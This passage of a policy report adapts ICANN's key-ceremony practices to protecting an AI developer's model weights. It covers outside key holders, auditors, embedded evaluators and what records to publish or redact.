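Larkfield should also adopt dual occupancy and extend it to the data centres that hold its wrapping keys. ICANN applies the rule to rooms that are empty for most of the year, whereas technicians work in Larkfield's data centres at night. If the online HSMs share a room with other equipment, every repair to that equipment needs two authorised people. Putting the HSMs in their own locked cage makes visits that need two people rare.

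Larkfield's cards have secret PINs, unlike ICANN's, so one leaked safe combination does less damage. Larkfield should still keep the cards and the recovery copies in separate safes, but it doesn't need deposit boxes inside the credentials safe. The PIN protects each card as a box key would, and staff can't bypass it by drilling.

Larkfield should check and sign the list on an offline computer. This protects only part of its system, because the HSMs that decrypt data keys have to be online. For the offline computer, Larkfield could start from ICANN's published operating system and replace the signing program.

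Rehearsals are worth adopting, with one addition. The witness should occasionally plant a fault, such as a bag number with two digits swapped or one wrong word in the hash, to see whether the approvers object. A group that has heard a hundred correct words in a row may well miss the first wrong one. Staff should plant faults only in rehearsals, so that nobody in a real session can dismiss a mismatch as a test.

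Larkfield should adapt ICANN's pre-made fallbacks. It can sign a spare list in advance, as in step 12, because a list contains no secrets, but it should never decrypt a data key in advance.

It should also practise recovery more thoroughly than ICANN, whose yearly inventory of shares doesn't test the cards. At Larkfield, five of the nine holders would meet each year, rebuild the recovery key in a spare HSM and decrypt a test data key that protects nothing. If the other four attend the following year with one of the first five, every share is used at least once in two years. IANA's procedure is a precedent for practising on harmless data, since each new HSM signs a duplicate of the ceremony's request to show that the device and the officers' cards work.

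Practice carries a risk, because the whole recovery key exists in one device for a few minutes. But if the developer never practises, it might discover during a real disaster that three of its five cards are blank. Larkfield should also review who holds what every quarter, as Microsoft recommends.

Larkfield's ceremony should omit ICANN's published PIN and the emergency rule that lets staff drill open the boxes and sign without the officers. ICANN keeps that rule because expired signatures would disrupt the whole internet, but an outage at Larkfield mainly hurts Larkfield and its customers. If its approvers can't meet before the list expires, servers that restart should stay down until three of them can.

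## Outside key holders, auditors and disclosure at an AI developer

Larkfield still has to decide who holds its cards and shares, who watches the sessions and how much to publish. ICANN opens its ceremonies to outsiders largely to win the trust of the people who have to install its key. Larkfield's servers will accept its keys whatever the public thinks, so it would instead involve outsiders to restrain its own managers and to reassure customers and governments that it guards a dangerous model properly.

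### A veto over the company's own leaders

If all seven of Larkfield's approvers are employees, its chief executive could order three of them to sign a list that releases the weights to a secret buyer's servers. The three might comply because they believed the order was lawful or feared for their jobs, while an outsider would have less to lose by refusing.

Giving outsiders two of the seven cards does not give them a veto, however, because the five employees can still provide the three required signatures. For outsiders to have a veto, the HSMs' firmware would have to count the two groups' signatures separately. The table assumes, as before, that each person has a 5% chance of being dishonest. It also assumes that each has a 10% chance of being unavailable when Larkfield needs them.

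| Signatures needed to add a program | Chance that enough outsiders would help if every employee obeyed a bad order | Chance that too few people are available |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 employees | No outsider needed | 1 in 5,700 |
| 2 of 4 employees and 1 of 3 outsiders | 1 in 7 | 1 in 210 |
| 2 of 4 employees and 2 of 3 outsiders | 1 in 140 | 1 in 32 |

Requiring two outsiders to sign gives much better protection, but Larkfield would too often be unable to approve an urgent repair. It should require one and send every new list to all three outsiders, so that the two who were absent can see what the third signed.

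Executives could still get around the outsiders' veto, because training usually leaves unencrypted copies of the weights and someone could keep one. The veto is therefore most useful at a developer that trains its models inside enclaves, or at least destroys the unencrypted copies in front of witnesses. Executives could also misuse the model through a program that the outsiders had properly approved, because the list controls which software loads the weights but not what people ask the model to do.

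### If the company fails

Outsiders could also help if Larkfield went bankrupt and its staff left, taking their knowledge and perhaps their recovery shares with them. A court-appointed administrator might then need the recovery key to sell the model or hand it to someone able to protect it.

Five of the nine shares rebuild that key. If each share has a 10% chance of being lost or unreadable, five outside holders could rebuild it without the employees' shares only 59% of the time, because all five of their shares would have to work. With seven outsiders and two employees, at least five outside shares would work 97% of the time. The outsiders would still need a recovery copy from a safe or the bank vault, so they couldn't decrypt anything on their own.

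Larkfield should write the holders' instructions while it is solvent, because in an insolvency creditors will want to sell the weights to the highest bidder, who may have poor security. The instructions should specify whose request the holders may act on and when they should destroy their shares instead. A court could override the instructions, but without them each holder would have to decide alone, perhaps under pressure from several sides.

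### Reasons to keep the cards inside

IANA publishes the names of its key holders, but Larkfield should give the names of its own only to its auditor, because it couldn't undo a theft of its weights. Approvers are safer than recovery holders, because their cards stay in the credentials safe and a kidnapper would get only a PIN. Recovery holders keep their shares elsewhere, and outside holders don't have company guards to protect them.

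Nationality is harder to settle. ICANN spreads its volunteers across many countries so that no single government can pressure a quorum of them. Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely to try to steal Larkfield's weights, and they could pressure a holder who has family in a hostile country. If Larkfield chooses only citizens of its home country, that country's government could easily compel all of them. Larkfield would probably accept that risk or add holders from closely allied countries. Lawyers would also have to check whether export rules cover a key share held by a foreign national.

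Outsiders can also slow a repair. Larkfield wants to assemble its approvers within three days of researchers finding a flaw, and an outsider may be on another continent. Employees can remove a flawed program without her, so her absence would prolong an outage but wouldn't leave the weights exposed.

She also takes on a legal risk. ICANN's volunteers have no contractual duty to turn up, but a business customer who lost service because she refused to sign might sue her. Few careful people would accept a card without a contract protecting them if they refused in good faith. Larkfield would probably also have to pay the outside card holders, and a large fee would weaken their independence.

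### Who might hold a card

The people best placed to do so are the embedded evaluators, outside researchers whom AI developers began admitting to their offices in autumn 2026. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could reach a ceremony room within the hour.

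Outside evaluators would still be a poor choice as key holders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the role of outside evaluator in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares it to that of the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A supervisor who also held a key to the vault would be inspecting her own work. CNA adds that model architecture is off limits to METR. A program that runs a model reveals much of the model's architecture, so under those terms an evaluator could review only separate software that handled the key.

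OpenAI's outside evaluators have short appointments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by six people, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. A card holder should serve for years, because each replacement requires new credentials and adds another person who knows the routine.

Independent directors are a better fit for one of the three outside cards. They have legal duties and can question the chief executive, though they owe their loyalty to the company. A retired security engineer and an academic could hold the other two. Larkfield could adapt OpenAI's rules for its evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods.

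### What the new auditors may examine

An auditor does not need to hold a smart card to oversee a key. Certificate authorities must have an auditor watch or review the creation of a root key. AI developers have recently promised to let outsiders check much of their work, but those promises include little about keys.

Anthropic's proposal for outside evaluators goes furthest. Amodei wants evaluators to report incidents and to verify that a company keeps to its safety commitments and practices, including the "operational, and safeguards practices they claim to be following", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has claimed publicly that two people must approve staff access to its weights, so METR could reasonably ask to see the approvals. If Anthropic published a rule about key ceremonies, METR could check that too. Evaluators would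 have less to check at a developer that has made no commitments about its keys.

According to CNA, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the third, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In the upper two tiers, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which the evaluators can dispute in public. An auditor of key custody would need at least the second tier's publication rights, because a company that had to approve the auditor's reports could suppress one about a broken seal.

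Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the four assessors' tasks, which concern how models behave during training, testing and internal use. METR, for example, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the listed tasks includes the custody of weights or keys.

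OpenAI's terms would also hamper an auditor who tried to examine a ceremony.

- **Withholding.** OpenAI can keep information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Almost any fact about an HSM could count as a security risk.
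- **Interviews.** If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI told NPR, the American public radio network, that assessors can ask to speak to others. But a safe controller who had seen a wrong bag number would probably want to talk privately first.
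- **Publication.** Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

Some of these limits make sense for visitors who work near a company's most valuable secrets. But they suit a study of model behaviour better than an audit of custody, which relies mainly on evidence of what particular people did at a particular time.

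The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September covers more developers, but in less detail. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company will have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. These controls concern what models can do, such as helping with chemical threats or hacking into other systems. The quoted commitments don't mention weights or keys.

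A company could read "controls" broadly enough to include the safeguards on its weights, but nothing requires it to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. But the companies have agreed to meet to set standards, and they could add key custody then.

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Unlike the accord, a law also binds companies that would rather not take part. More laws may follow, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on five principles, one of which is testing and auditing and another embedded evaluators.

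| Arrangement | Main subject | Does it reach key custody? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Probably, where Anthropic has made a public claim |
| OpenAI's four assessors | How models behave, and whether safeguards catch bad behaviour | Not in the first phase |
| White House accord | Controls on what models can do | Only if a company chooses to include it |
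| Illinois, from 2028 | Audits required by law | Only if the requirement covers how a company protects its weights |

### An auditor in Larkfield's room

Larkfield shouldn't wait for any of these to apply to its keys. It should hire a firm that already audits certificate authorities, because those auditors know how an HSM ceremony should be run, while an expert in model behaviour probably wouldn't notice a mistake such as a badly sealed bag.

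The auditor should attend the set-up sessions and every destruction of a key, because nobody can observe these later and a mistake in either could be permanent. She could attend one or two of the quarterly sessions each year without warning and review the records of the rest. Larkfield could also have her attend all four, which would take only 18 hours a year. On an ordinary day, she would be useful mainly because she is free to ask awkward questions of people who work together all year.

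She should also compare the script with Larkfield's published rules before the session. Otherwise she could watch staff correctly follow a script that contains a mistake, as BDO did at Let's Encrypt.

Somebody also has to act on her findings. Browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority after a bad audit, so the authority has a strong reason to fix the problems. An AI developer faces no equivalent pressure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence development decisions. The accord partly addresses this, because each company has agreed to have an independent board committee that receives the outside auditors' reports and makes sure that staff fix the problems. Larkfield's auditor should report directly to that committee, which should have the power to remove programs from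 the list. Large customers could help by requiring a clean opinion in their contracts.

CNA reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators. ICANN has the same weakness, since its affiliate PTI is responsible for arranging audits of its own ceremonies. Larkfield could let the board committee choose the audit firm and replace it every few years.

### Sorting ICANN's files

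Larkfield's locks and quorums, like ICANN's, should hold even if a thief has read how they work. But Larkfield's records contain information that ICANN's don't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public, and both apply here: it could help malicious actors, and it is commercially sensitive.

| What ICANN publishes or keeps | What Larkfield should do | Reason |
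|---|---|---|
| Rules on roles and quorums | Publish | A thief gains little, and other people may find mistakes |
| Offline operating system and its hash | Publish | It contains no secrets, and anyone can look for bugs |
| Auditor's opinion | Publish | Customers and governments need it |
| Destruction certificates | Publish | They name equipment that no longer exists |
| Draft script | Redact, and publish after the session | The date would tell a thief when the safes will be open |
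| Annotated script | Redact | It names people, equipment and groups of servers |
| Signing and HSM logs from the offline session | Redact | They identify equipment and approved programs |
| Video | Show only to the auditor | It shows faces, safes and bag numbers, and perhaps a secret on a screen |
| Live broadcast | Omit | It would reveal the same things at once, with no chance to redact them |
| Names of outside holders | Show only to the auditor | Criminals could threaten them |
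| Door and alarm logs | Show only to the auditor, as ICANN does | They reveal when the site is empty |

Larkfield also has records with no counterpart at ICANN. The log of every data key release would be the most useful one for catching a theft, but the auditor should be the only outsider to see it, because a competitor who learned that the HSMs released the key 500 times a week could estimate how many copies of the model Larkfield was running. The auditor should also be the only outsider to see the approved program's source code, at least until Larkfield has separated the part that handles keys from the part that reveals how the model works.

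Larkfield can still make its private records harder to alter without detection. At the end of a session, staff compute a hash of the complete record, including the video, and publish the hash that day. If someone edits the video a month later, the record the auditor receives will no longer match the published hash. For short documents, staff should add a long random number before computing the hash and give that number to the auditor. Otherwise an outsider who guessed that a log named one of ten server groups could hash all ten versions and see which one matched.

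Redaction needs limits because a developer will be most tempted to remove the findings that embarrass it. The terms thezvi quotes bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and they allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Larkfield's auditor should have both protections.

Larkfield should be most open about exceptions. It should publish a sentence or two about each one, without names or serial numbers, and say what staff changed afterwards. If the exception exposed a flaw that staff haven't yet fixed, Larkfield could delay publication, but only until a deadline agreed with the auditor. A report that a witness once missed a wrong bag number would tell a thief almost nothing useful, and it might help another developer correct its own script.
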